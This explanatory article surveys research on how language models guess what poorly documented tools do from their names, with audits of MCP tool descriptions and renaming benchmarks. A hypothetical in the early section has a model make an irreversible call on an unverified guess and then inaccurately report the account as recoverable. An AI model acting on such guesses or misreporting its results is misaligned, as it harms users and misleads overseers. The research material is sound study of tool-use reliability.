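# How AI models guess what undocumented tools do from their names (confabulated affordances)

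## What a model is told about a tool and what it has to guess

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. To look up a share price, send an email or delete a file, it needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that it calls by writing the function's name and arguments. The people who build a tool usually supply a short description for the model to work from, but the description is often incomplete. It may name a parameter (one of the function's inputs) without explaining what it does, or give only the name of the tool. Models then commonly infer the behaviour from the name and act as though someone had confirmed the inference. A behaviour that a model attributes to a tool in this way is a *confabulated affordance*.

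### How a tool call works

Much of today's tool use runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anyone can write an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools. Any compatible application can fetch the list and offer it to a model. Each tool comes with a schema, machine-readable text that gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types. The schema often also describes in ordinary language what the tool does, but the specification makes this description optional.

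*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a user's request for Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025 from start to finish. The application collects the schemas of all connected tools and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes, next to the user's question. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and writes a call with two arguments, `ticker="AAPL"` and `financial_type="quarterly_income_statement"`. So far, the call is only a line of text. The application recognises it as a call, checks the arguments against the schema and passes them to the server, which runs the function. The result, a set of income statements, goes back into the prompt, and the model writes either another call or the answer.

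Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write a tool as a set of four things:

*t* = {name, description, parameters, executable}

The executable is the code that runs. Abbreviate the four parts to *n*, *d*, *p* and *e*, and let *q* be the user's request. With *k* tools on offer, the model's output *s* is then a sample from a probability distribution:

*s* ~ *P*(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ))

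The executable *e* does not appear on the right-hand side. The server computes a result *r* = *e*(arguments) only after the call, and the model's next output depends on *r* too. So the model never sees the code and observes its behaviour only through what it returns.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) prints the definition of a tool called `webpage-to-markdown` beside its code. The description is "Convert a webpage to markdown", and the only parameter is the page's address. The original code checked only that the address was not empty, so the tool would also fetch pages from inside the private network of the machine it ran on. A maintainer later added a check to prevent this. The definition gave a model no way to determine whether the check was there.

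### A tool with no description

Take an invented tool, `archive_user(id, hard)`. The schema gives `id` as a string and `hard` as true or false, and there is no description. An office manager writes that Maria Silva has left, that her account should come off the active list, and that she may be back in the spring and will want it again. What would a call to this tool do? "Archive" could mean any of these:

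- hide the account from lists and change nothing else;
- block the log-in and keep the data where it is;
- move the record and the user's files to slower storage, from which an administrator can bring them back;
- write a copy of the data to a file and leave the account running;
- start a waiting period, after which the system deletes the account.

And "hard" could mean "erase instead of hiding", as in the programmer's phrase "hard delete". It could override a safeguard, so that the archiving goes through even if the user has unpaid invoices. It could end the user's open sessions at once. Or it could make the archive permanent by protecting it from later clean-up. Five readings of one word and four of the other give twenty combinations. Most describe a tool that some company might well have built, and all twenty have exactly the same schema. The schema specifies which values are valid, but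 not what they do. The application will reject `hard="maybe"` and accept both `true` and `false`.

A model will probably call `archive_user(id="u_4821", hard=false)`, because archiving is the reversible alternative to deletion in most software and `false` looks like the careful setting for anything called "hard". But suppose the company's code deletes archived accounts after ninety days unless they were archived with `hard=true`. The model's call would then lead to the account's deletion. The tool returns `{"status": "ok"}`, the model reports that it has archived Maria's account and can restore it later, and nobody learns otherwise for months. A one-sentence description of what `hard` does would have prevented the mistake.

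Guesses of this sort are usually right, which makes the problem hard to notice. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 212 tasks with working tools, then removed all the documentation except the names. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 64.9% of the tasks with full documentation and 62.4% without any. The researchers suggest that the stronger models worked out what the tools did from cues such as tool and parameter names. They did not test this by removing the names too, and the models are now old. Still, the 2.5-point drop is small enough that a developer could leave a tool undocumented, try it a few times and see nothing wrong.

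### Affordance and confabulation

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A pond's surface, for example, affords standing to a water bug but not to a person. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson treats an affordance as a fact about the animal and its surroundings together, which holds whether or not the animal notices it. Donald Norman brought the word into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), which focuses on what users think they can do with an object. People push a door with a flat plate, for example, and pull one with a handle. William Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) separates what an object allows from the information available about it, which Norman's use of the word had combined. An affordance is hidden if that information is missing, and false if the information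 is present but the affordance is not, as with a handle on a door that only opens when pushed.

Gaver's distinction between affordances and the information about them fits software tools closely. The executable determines what a tool allows, and the model learns about it from the tool's name, description and parameters. `archive_user` has a hidden affordance, deletion after ninety days, and a false one, the easy recovery that its name suggests.

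*Confabulation* is a term from neurology. A patient with a damaged memory, asked about yesterday, may give a fluent and plausible account of things that never happened, without intending to deceive or realizing that the account is made up. Some writers on language models prefer the word to "hallucination" because the model perceives nothing. The relevant similarity is that both the patient and the model fill a gap with something plausible and don't mark it as a guess. Using the word doesn't imply anything about what, if anything, the model experiences.

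A confabulated affordance is a capability or behaviour that a model attributes to a tool with no evidence beyond the tool's name, and acts on as if it were known. This is a descriptive phrase rather than an established technical term; researchers more often write about tool hallucination or underspecified documentation. It is broader than Gaver's false affordance because it includes correct guesses. If a model assumes from the name that `archive_user` is reversible and archives Maria's account on that basis, it has confabulated even if the assumption is correct.

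Inferring what a tool does from its name is part of ordinary competence. Programmers choose names to inform, and an experienced engineer who sees `archive_user` will also expect it to be reversible. But a name is only weak evidence. The definition covers cases where a model goes from "this is probably reversible" to making a call that is safe only if it is reversible, without checking or telling the user. It does not cover a model that draws the same inference and then looks for a `restore_user` function or asks the office manager before making the call.

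Two other errors are easy to confuse with this one. A model may call a tool that does not exist, such as `restore_user` when the server offers no such function. Software catches this at once because there is nothing to run. A model may also invent a fact about the user's affairs, even when the tool is fully documented, for instance by picking one of two Maria Silvas when only the office manager knows which of them has left. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) describes a similar error. A model that had to reply to an email wrote that it would "assume" the message had the identifier 12345678, when a search would have found the real one. The reply function worked as its name suggests, but the model was wrong about what was in the mailbox.

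### Two reasons why behaviour goes undocumented

Nobody wrote down what `archive_user` does. Hallinan and colleagues call this documentation opacity, where the behaviour is regular and a person could state it, but the documentation is missing or wrong. They distinguish it from intrinsic opacity, where the behaviour is too complex to write down. For example, a search engine's schema is very simple because it takes a single string, but its makers cannot predict how it will rank the results for every query.

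To fill the first kind of gap, someone has to write the missing sentence or the model has to obtain it. No description will completely fill the second kind, so a user has to rely on something more like experience. Guessing from a name is risky in both cases. A wrong guess about `hard` is simply wrong, while a model that assumes `search_papers` is good at finding papers may be right for chemistry and wrong for law.

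### How good public descriptions are

MCP has made the first kind measurable because so many of its tools are public. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code of public servers. They dropped every tool with a missing or unreadable description or a missing parameter list, which left 1,056,806. At most, then, about a fifth of the tools had no description, and the true share may be well below that because some were dropped for the other reasons.

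Narrower audits give very different figures for that share. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, read the source code of 2,214 Python servers and found that 2,170 of 19,200 tools, or 11.3%, had no description. They explain that the standard Python toolkit can take the description from the docstring, a comment that programmers write at the top of a function, and a programmer who leaves it out may not realise that the tool will have no description. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry, tried to start each one as it stood and requested its list of tools. Only 195 servers started, and all but seven of their 2,766 tools had a description. Shi, Fu and colleagues, who requested tool lists from 100 popular servers in the same way, found one empty description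 among 1,856 tools.

The method probably explains much of the gap. A search of source code picks up abandoned and half-finished projects, but the tools on a server that won't start never reach a model. An agent using public servers will therefore rarely encounter a tool with no description at all.

Poor descriptions are common. Shi, Fu and colleagues sorted the descriptions by content and found that 65.19% gave only the tool's basic function, in about fifteen tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The parameter descriptions were empty for 9.7% of the tools. "Archives a user" would count as a basic description, but it rules out hardly any of the twenty readings above.

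Hasan and colleagues report by far the worst figures. They had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers on six points, and 97.1% fell short on at least one. The purpose was unclear in 56% and the meaning of the parameters in 84.3%, while 89.8% did not state the tool's limits. The scale is demanding, requiring examples of use and at least three or four sentences, so the 97.1% reflects the standard as much as the tools. The 84.3% is harder to dismiss, since parameters are what a model most needs guidance on when it calls a tool. Having a large company behind a server does not seem to help. Official servers as a group scored no better than those of volunteers, and the entire description of `create_invoice` on PayPal's official server was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link".

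Some tool descriptions are wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with code and found a mismatch in 11.2% of the tools that had a description. When they checked a sample by hand, 96% of the mismatches were real. The most common type was a described function that the code did not perform, and about a quarter were side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, also relied on a model's judgement. Across 10,831 servers, they counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns. They sometimes treat these counts as servers and sometimes as tools, so the counts are hard to turn into rates.

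These audits cover only public tools, not the functions that companies write for their own use, which would normally include a tool like `archive_user`. Patel and colleagues state that documentation for these internal functions is often missing, outdated or inconsistent. This is plausible, but they cite earlier software research for it and don't measure it themselves.

### When the model sees only names

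Good tool descriptions take up space in the prompt. Based on averages from Shi, Fu and colleagues, the text for one tool and its parameters is about 155 tokens long. The largest server in Afsar's sample listed 300 tools, which at that rate would add some 46,000 tokens to the prompt before the user had typed anything. Hasan and colleagues mention one response to this problem, Tool Search, which lets a model look for a tool when it needs one, so the application doesn't have to load every definition at the start.

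In some set-ups of this kind, the model starts with only a list of names. To use `archive_user` properly, it must first request the tool by name or keyword so that the application adds the full schema to the prompt. However good the documentation is, the model has to decide from the name whether to request it. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which tool choice can fail, and both can happen with a list of names. The model may pass over the right tool and call nothing because the name didn't resemble the request. For example, an office manager who wants an account "suspended" may be told that no such function exists. The model may also request the wrong tool, find that its schema roughly fits, and never look at a better one on the list. If it skips the request and writes a call from the name alone, it has to guess the parameters too, even though it could have requested the schema.

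## Why names have so much influence on models

If names explain why GPT-4o's performance fell so little when Xiong and colleagues removed the documentation, the model must have learned to infer a lot from a name. Training offers several ways to learn this. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text and code, where names usually match behaviour. It also memorises some of that code, and a familiar name can trigger recall of it. In post-training, when developers turn the model into an assistant that uses tools, choosing a tool by its name can earn as much reward as reading its description.

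### Convention as evidence

Programmers choose names for other programmers to read, so the names mostly follow conventions. A function whose name starts with `get_` normally reads something and changes nothing, and a parameter called `limit` normally caps the number of results. Models learn these conventions in pretraining because knowing them makes code easier to predict.

How much can one word tell a model? Take `archive_user` again, with invented numbers. Suppose that half of all functions that take a user off the active list keep the user's data, and the other half eventually delete it. Programmers have put "archive" in the names of 49% of the functions that keep the data and 1% of those that delete it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a function with "archive" in its name keeps the data:

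*P*(keeps | "archive") = (0.49 × 0.5) / (0.49 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.98

The word raises the estimate from 50% to 98%, and the inference is sound. A model that acts on it will guess correctly for 98 of every 100 such tools. But Maria Silva's employer has one of the other two, and nothing in the name sets it apart, so the model is as confident about this tool as about the 98 conventional ones.

A confident prior also makes later evidence less likely to change a model's guess. Suppose the tool's response contains the field `expires_in_days: 90`, which is ten times as likely to come from a tool that deletes data as from one that keeps it. The odds that the tool keeps the data fall from 49 to 1 to 4.9 to 1, which is still an 83% probability. If the tool's name had been meaningless, the odds would have started at 1 to 1 and fallen to 1 to 10, or 9%, and a model would have expected deletion. Nobody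 has shown that models carry out this calculation, but a system that predicts code well has to behave roughly as if it did.

### Names as keys to memorised code

A name can also lead a model to recall a particular piece of code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) treat code as having two channels, the structure, which determines what a program does, and the names, which convey its purpose to human readers. They changed the names in existing programs without changing the structure and measured how much worse the models did.

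The researchers first asked models to summarise code. One program was a Python version of Minesweeper, with names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. GPT-4o recognised the game, but after the researchers replaced the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across ClassEval, a set of Python classes that resemble ordinary software, replacing the names lowered GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3, the least affected of the four models, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On LiveCodeBench, a set of solutions to programming competitions, no model lost more than 5.6 points. Competitors tend to use names of one or two letters, so replacing them removed little information.

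These losses don't show much by themselves. The purpose of a program is partly in its names, and a human reader would miss them too. The researchers' other task was to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names at all. They selected 37 ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions with complicated control flow and renamed everything in four ways:

- neutral placeholders, such as `var1` and `method2`;
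- look-alike strings that are hard to tell apart;
- words from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

The percentages of correct first answers on LiveCodeBench were:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated words | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
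| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every renaming lowered every score in the table. The ClassEval results were less uniform, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better there with placeholders than with the original names. In the table, look-alike strings lowered scores the most for all four models. If models relied only on what names mean, misleading names should have lowered them the most, so part of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of telling the variables apart.

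To test whether memory played a part, Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed each program's correct output from the one in the published benchmark. They dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, to make accidental matches unlikely. A model that has memorised the benchmark may give the old output instead of working out the new one from the code. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output for nine LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading names. The researchers conclude that names prompt models to retrieve memorised pairs of code and output.

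The counts are small, but a wrong answer that exactly matches an old benchmark is hard to explain except by memory. Memory can't explain all of the lost points, though, because DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench and still lost up to 7.5 points there.

The models in these experiments were given the entire program, and the names still affected their answers. With a tool, the prompt doesn't include the code. If a function is called `send_message`, a model may assume that it has the same defaults and limits as a popular messaging library, with no code to show whether that is wrong.

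### What training on fixed tools rewards

Post-training is another reason models rely on names. Suppose a developer trains an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, to buy things in a simulated online shop. The agent has two actions, `search` and `click`, each with a description. It could learn to read the descriptions and choose the action that fits, or it could learn to write `search` and then `click` whenever it shops and ignore the descriptions.

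As long as the shop stays the same, both strategies produce the same calls. The reward depends only on the calls, so it doesn't favor the first strategy over the second. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) make this argument in *One Task, Many Interfaces* and class the result as shortcut learning, which means solving a training task with a cue that happens to work there. The argument doesn't establish which strategy a model will learn. Matching a familiar word is probably easier to learn than interpreting a paragraph, but the only way to know which one a model has learned is to rename the actions and see what it does.

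Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in 16 simulated environments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, using a method they call PIPE. They studied a common kind of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in which a weaker model learns to imitate records of a stronger one carrying out tasks. They replaced the action names with synonyms in one test and with meaningless symbols in another. The detailed description of every action stayed in the prompt, so an agent that relied on the descriptions should have performed almost as well as before.

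In WebShop, the simulated shop, some agents lost nearly all of their score when the names changed. The middle-sized model in AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models trained on such records, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no fine-tuning on these records, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, so the renamed task was no harder in itself. Tajdini and colleagues later repeated the test with the smallest AgentLM model. Its reward dropped from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`, and to zero when they swapped the two original names.

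The transcripts show agents repeating the old command names after being corrected. One agent had to buy a men's dress shirt in a version of the shop where `click` had become `press`. It wrote `click`, and the environment returned a message that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press` instead, but the agent wrote `click` again. Another agent kept writing `go to` after similar corrections in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the action was now `navigate to`.

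In one case on ALFWorld, training also did net harm. After Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B themselves, its success rate rose from 46% to 51% with the original names, but fell from 47% to 36.5% with synonyms and from 52% to 37.5% with symbols. A developer who tested the model only on the original names would have seen a modest improvement and missed both declines.

To measure the preference for old names directly, the researchers offered two names for each action, the one from training and a synonym, and both worked. They then computed what they call interface reliance over *K* tasks:

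IR = exp( (1/*K*) Σₖ log( (*n*ₖ,old + 1) / (*n*ₖ,new + 1) ) )

Here *n*ₖ,old and *n*ₖ,new are the numbers of times the agent used the old and new names in task *k*. A value of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the two larger AgentLM models scored 15.5 and 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. But in WebShop, the same two AgentLM models scored 1.00 and 0.93. They used the new names about as often as the old ones when both were available, even though they failed almost completely when only the new names were available. A simple preference for familiar names therefore can't explain their failure in WebShop, and the paper offers no other explanation for the mismatch.

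The strength of the effect varied widely. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a different set of records, it scored 86.4 in WebShop and stayed above 80 under both renamings. Agents also did well in environments with few actions and plenty of training data, such as one where the only action was to submit a database query. The researchers suggest that an agent with few actions has more chance to learn what each one does. This is plausible, but WebShop has only two actions and produced the worst drop in scores. Longer training sometimes helped. When Qwen3-8B trained on a database task, its scores with new names fell early on while its score with the original names rose, but the scores with new names later recovered.

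The worst results come from old or small models, and it is unclear how far they apply to today's leading models, whose developers can train them on thousands of different tools and vary or mask the names. But even the newer GPT-5-mini, which lost only two points in WebShop with synonyms, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests use a model's calls as evidence of its reasons. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the choice of tool before the model had written anything. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses in later computations. For each tool, the researchers took two or three requests that called for it, recorded the hidden state just before the tool's name would appear, and averaged the results to get what they call a tool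 vector.

Tool vectors have two uses. To read a choice, the researchers compared the hidden state for a new request with all the tool vectors and picked the closest. To change a choice from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added a multiple of the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state *h*:

*h* ← *h* + α(*v*_b − *v*_a)

The main test used 15 tools, such as `get_weather`, `set_alarm` and `get_stock_price`. The models saw the names of the tools and their parameters but no descriptions, and they chose the right tool for 80% to 100% of the test requests. The researchers then made changes intended to redirect each request to each of the 14 other tools. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, these changes produced a call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 combinations. Random changes of the same size did so in at most three combinations.

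In the researchers' control experiments, a small language program given only the user's request, and no tools, identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did. The hidden state may therefore reflect that the user wants to know about the weather, rather than the model's knowledge of what `get_weather` does.

Getting a model to call a different tool doesn't mean the new call will make sense. The researchers counted a success when the model wrote the target tool's name, and most targets did not suit the request. When they pushed "Set alarm for 7am" towards the stock price tool, Gemma 3 4B asked for the price of Apple shares, and Llama 3.1 8B made up a ticker symbol, ALRM.

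In the model's last layer, the change mostly just made the first token of the new name more likely. The method could never switch a call between any two of the four tools whose names started with `get`. In the middle layers, the change had a further effect, so the model makes part of the choice before it starts writing the name. These results show where the choice happens, but not what the model takes the tool to do.

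After switching tools, models often filled in arguments that fitted the new tool, which might look like knowledge of how to use it. To test this, Wu and colleagues left the hidden state unchanged and wrote the new tool's name into the start of the model's answer. This worked at least as well as changing the hidden state. On 23 requests where Llama 3.1 8B had switched tools, each method produced 13 calls with the right parameters. When the researchers also replaced the parameter names with labels such as `p1` and `p2`, the share of calls with the right parameters fell from 70% to 10% for Gemma 3 4B and from 53% to 30% for Llama. Once the tool's name is written, it and the parameter names seem to be enough for a model to produce a call that looks competent.

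Names did not override all other information. When the tools had descriptions and the researchers renamed them `tool_00` to `tool_14`, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still picked the right one every time, and Gemma 3 4B did so 80% of the time. In another variant, the researchers shuffled the ordinary names among the tools. In five of seven models, pushing the model towards a tool then produced the tool's name on the shuffled list, not the one a reader would expect. Even these fairly small models had connected the names with other information in the list. But analysing hidden states cannot reveal information the model never received, such as whether `archive_user` deletes accounts after ninety days.

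### Fitting names to the model's expectations

If models expect tools to have certain names, developers can give them those names. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, noticed that small models often ignore the list in the prompt and call a tool that isn't on it but has a plausible name. Their remedy, PA-Tool, lets the model rename the tools and parameters before it uses them:

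1. The model reads the description of a tool or parameter and proposes 32 names for it, with some randomness so that the proposals vary.
2. The program counts, for each proposal, how many of the others are nearly the same. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest proposal. The researchers call this count peakedness.
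3. The proposal with the highest count becomes the new name. If there is a tie, the winner is the one closest to the name that the model proposes with the randomness switched off.

The application keeps a table of old and new names and translates each call, so nobody has to change the tools. The count is based on the idea that a model keeps returning to patterns it met often in training. To check this, the researchers trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool schemas and found that peakedness rose by up to 25.8%. This shows that exposure increases peakedness, though other things may increase it too.

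The new names helped small models considerably. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of single-turn cases on the RoTBench benchmark, up from 58.1%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, its success rate at picking several tools for one request rose from 78.7% to 88.3%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the original names. Calls to plausible tools that did not exist fell by 80%. The effect was weaker in longer tasks. In simulated conversations with retail customers, such errors fell from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models gained less on average, and one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got slightly worse at picking several tools.

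It is less clear that the gains come from fitting names to a particular model. When two people with software backgrounds renamed the MetaTool tools by hand, Llama 3.1 8B's score for distinguishing similar tools rose from 61.5% to 69.3%, close to the 70.4% it reached with PA-Tool's names. Names chosen by a Qwen model also helped Llama. Some of the original names were bad. A tool that turns text into ASCII lettering was called `Figlet`, and one that reads web pages and PDFs was called `universal`. PA-Tool renamed them `ascii_converter` and `web_analyzer`.

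Three annotators with software development experience also compared the old and new names of all 199 tools, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the new names 0.69 points higher for ease of understanding and 0.66 points higher for how well they matched the tool's function. They preferred the new name in about half of their responses and the old one in about a tenth. They disliked a few changes that made a clear name vaguer, such as `ProductComparison` to `compare_options`. On the whole, though, the names that models expect are also clear to programmers, which makes sense if both learned from the same code.

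So a model's reliance on names is often useful, and developers can make it more useful by following naming conventions. This helps only if the tool also behaves conventionally. PA-Tool works from the tool's description, so if the description of `archive_user` left out the deletion after ninety days, the most expected name would probably still be `archive_user`.

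## What models do when names tell them nothing

Researchers have tested how well models can use tools after removing the tools' names, descriptions, or both. In simple tasks, names and descriptions give largely the same information, so a model that loses one can often manage with the other. Most models do badly without either, but a few recent ones cope by trying the tools until they know enough of them to do the job.

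### Names without descriptions

GPT-4o lost only 2.5 points when Xiong and colleagues took away everything except the names. They ran the same test on eight other models and also removed the documentation in parts. The tools were public online services with patchy documentation, so the researchers first had a language model fill the gaps. They then deleted the descriptions of the parameters, the descriptions of what each tool did, or both. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

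| Model | Full documentation | No parameter descriptions | No tool descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
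| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 58.1 |

The largest loss was 7.1 points, for Qwen2.5 72B without parameter descriptions. For every model except GPT-4o, removing the parameter descriptions lowered scores more than removing the tool descriptions. The researchers suggest that a model can often infer what a tool does from its parameters, but can't infer which value a parameter needs just from what the tool does. `archive_user` fits this explanation, since "archive" narrows the possibilities while `hard` could mean many things.

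The smaller differences in the table are probably noise. Llama 3.1 8B did better without tool descriptions than with them, and Qwen2.5 72B did better with no documentation than with tool descriptions alone. There were 212 tasks, so two points is about four tasks. The models also saw the result of each call before making the next one, so some completed tasks may include a wrong guess that the model later corrected.

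### Descriptions without names

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, started with questions that people had written about 11 databases, each paired with a database query that answers it. They turned the queries into more than 2,500 working tools. In one experiment, they renamed the functions `FUNC_0`, `FUNC_1` and so on, and the parameters `ARG_1`, `ARG_2` and so on, but kept the descriptions.

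The effect depended on which of three sets of tools the models had:

| | REST-BIRD | SLOT-BIRD | SEL-BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools on offer | 125 | 7 | 49 |
| Average number of calls needed | 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Best agent's score with the original names | 50% | 15% | 17% |
| Effect of renaming | slight drop | near zero | near zero |

In REST-BIRD, every question has a tool that answers it in one call. One tool, whose name begins with `get_free_meal_count_ratio`, is described as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", and its only parameter as "Name of the county". The tool's description repeats its name almost word for word, so a model loses very little information when the name becomes `FUNC_12`. The small models that Wu and colleagues tested with names such as `tool_00` were in a similar position, and most still chose correctly every time.

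SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as `filter_data`, `sort_data` and `retrieve_data`, that a model has to combine. To find out what Angela Sanders is studying, it must filter a table of students by first name, filter the result by last name and then retrieve the column with the subject. SEL-BIRD splits the same operations into many narrower tools. In both sets, one bad call usually makes the final answer wrong, so small drops in accuracy per call compound. If, for example, renaming lowers the chance of getting each call right from 60% to 40%, the chance of getting three calls in a row right falls from 22% to 6%.

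The wording of the descriptions may also have contributed. The description of `sort_data` refers to its parameter by name ("the chosen key='key_name'"). If the researchers didn't update this text when they renamed the parameter, it mentioned a parameter that no longer existed, so models had a misleading description as well as a meaningless name.

The two severe failures are less dramatic than they sound, because even with the original names the best agents answered only 15% and 17% of these questions. The models were also from GPT-4o's generation. Several of the same researchers have since built a larger benchmark, IBM's *VAKRA* (2026), which has over 8,000 tools and a public leaderboard that accepts newer models. Its documentation does not describe a test with renamed tools.

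### Neither names nor descriptions

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, removed nearly every clue at once. Their benchmark has 28 tools for examining a simulated computer, for example to list the files in a folder, read a file or check whether a network port is open. They scrambled four things:

- Each tool gets a random name such as `fn_3d8a`, and the model sees a list of these names with no descriptions or parameters.
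- Parameters have labels such as `arg_0`. The model finds out which ones a tool takes by calling it wrongly, which returns an error message with the right labels and types.
- The fields in a tool's results also have random labels, such as `out_c2b`.
- Two random words, different in each episode, stand for success and failure.

Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their ordinary names.

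In one episode, an agent's first task was to find a passcode. The tool names gave no clues, so it guessed from the task that `fn_d588` read files. It called the tool and got an error, which corrected the guess. It then tried `fn_32e7`, whose result pointed to an environment variable, a named setting stored by the operating system. A third tool, `fn_b2b9`, turned out to read such settings and returned the passcode.

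This kind of guessing is safe in the benchmark because all 28 tools only look things up. On a company's real system, `fn_d588` might be `archive_user`, and a trial call could start a 90-day countdown to an account's deletion.

An episode has five tasks, each requiring four of the tools. The agent can take up to 100 actions per task and keeps its record of earlier calls, so it can reuse what it has learned. It completes the episode only if it solves all five tasks. Each model attempted 20 episodes in each condition.

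The hardest condition combines three further difficulties. Between tasks, a quarter of the tools exchange names. Each valid call has a 15% chance of failing with a timeout message. And in some tasks, the agent has to submit its answer within ten actions of a particular command, or the system resets and generates new values. The percentages of completed episodes for eight of the 15 models, and the mean for all 15, were:

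| Model | Normal names | Scrambled | Scrambled, names exchanged | Scrambled, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
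| Mean of all 15 | 93 | 32 | 23 | 3 |

Few of the models scored near the mean of 32%. With scrambled tools, three completed every episode, six completed none, and the other six ranged from 5% to 60%. Newer models often did much better than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60% and Sonnet 5 completed all of them, while Google's Pro model went from 45% in version 2.5 to 100% in version 3.1. The leading models of late 2026 came out after these tests, and the basic scrambled condition may well be easy for them. But recent models don't always do well, since GPT-5.4 completed only 10%.

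Counting whole episodes also makes the fall look steeper, because one failed task makes the whole episode count as failed. The average number of tasks solved, out of five, fell from 4.88 to 2.31 with scrambled tools and to 0.84 with all the difficulties. GPT-5.4 completed a tenth of the episodes but solved about two tasks per episode.

Toh and colleagues say the results show that most models depend heavily on "semantic cues". This is fair if the phrase covers everything they scrambled. The 61-point fall in the mean can't be attributed to tool names alone, because the models also lost descriptions, parameter labels and readable results. Isolating the effect of names would require scrambling them and leaving everything else unchanged. *Live API-Bench* comes closer to this, and the effect it measured in one-call tasks was slight.

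### Trying the tools one by one

With normal names, models hardly needed to explore. Each task takes at least five actions (four tool calls and a submission), so an episode of five tasks takes at least 25. GPT-5.4 averaged 25.0, so it almost never made an unnecessary call. With scrambled tools, completed episodes averaged from 80.8 actions for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 129.7 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

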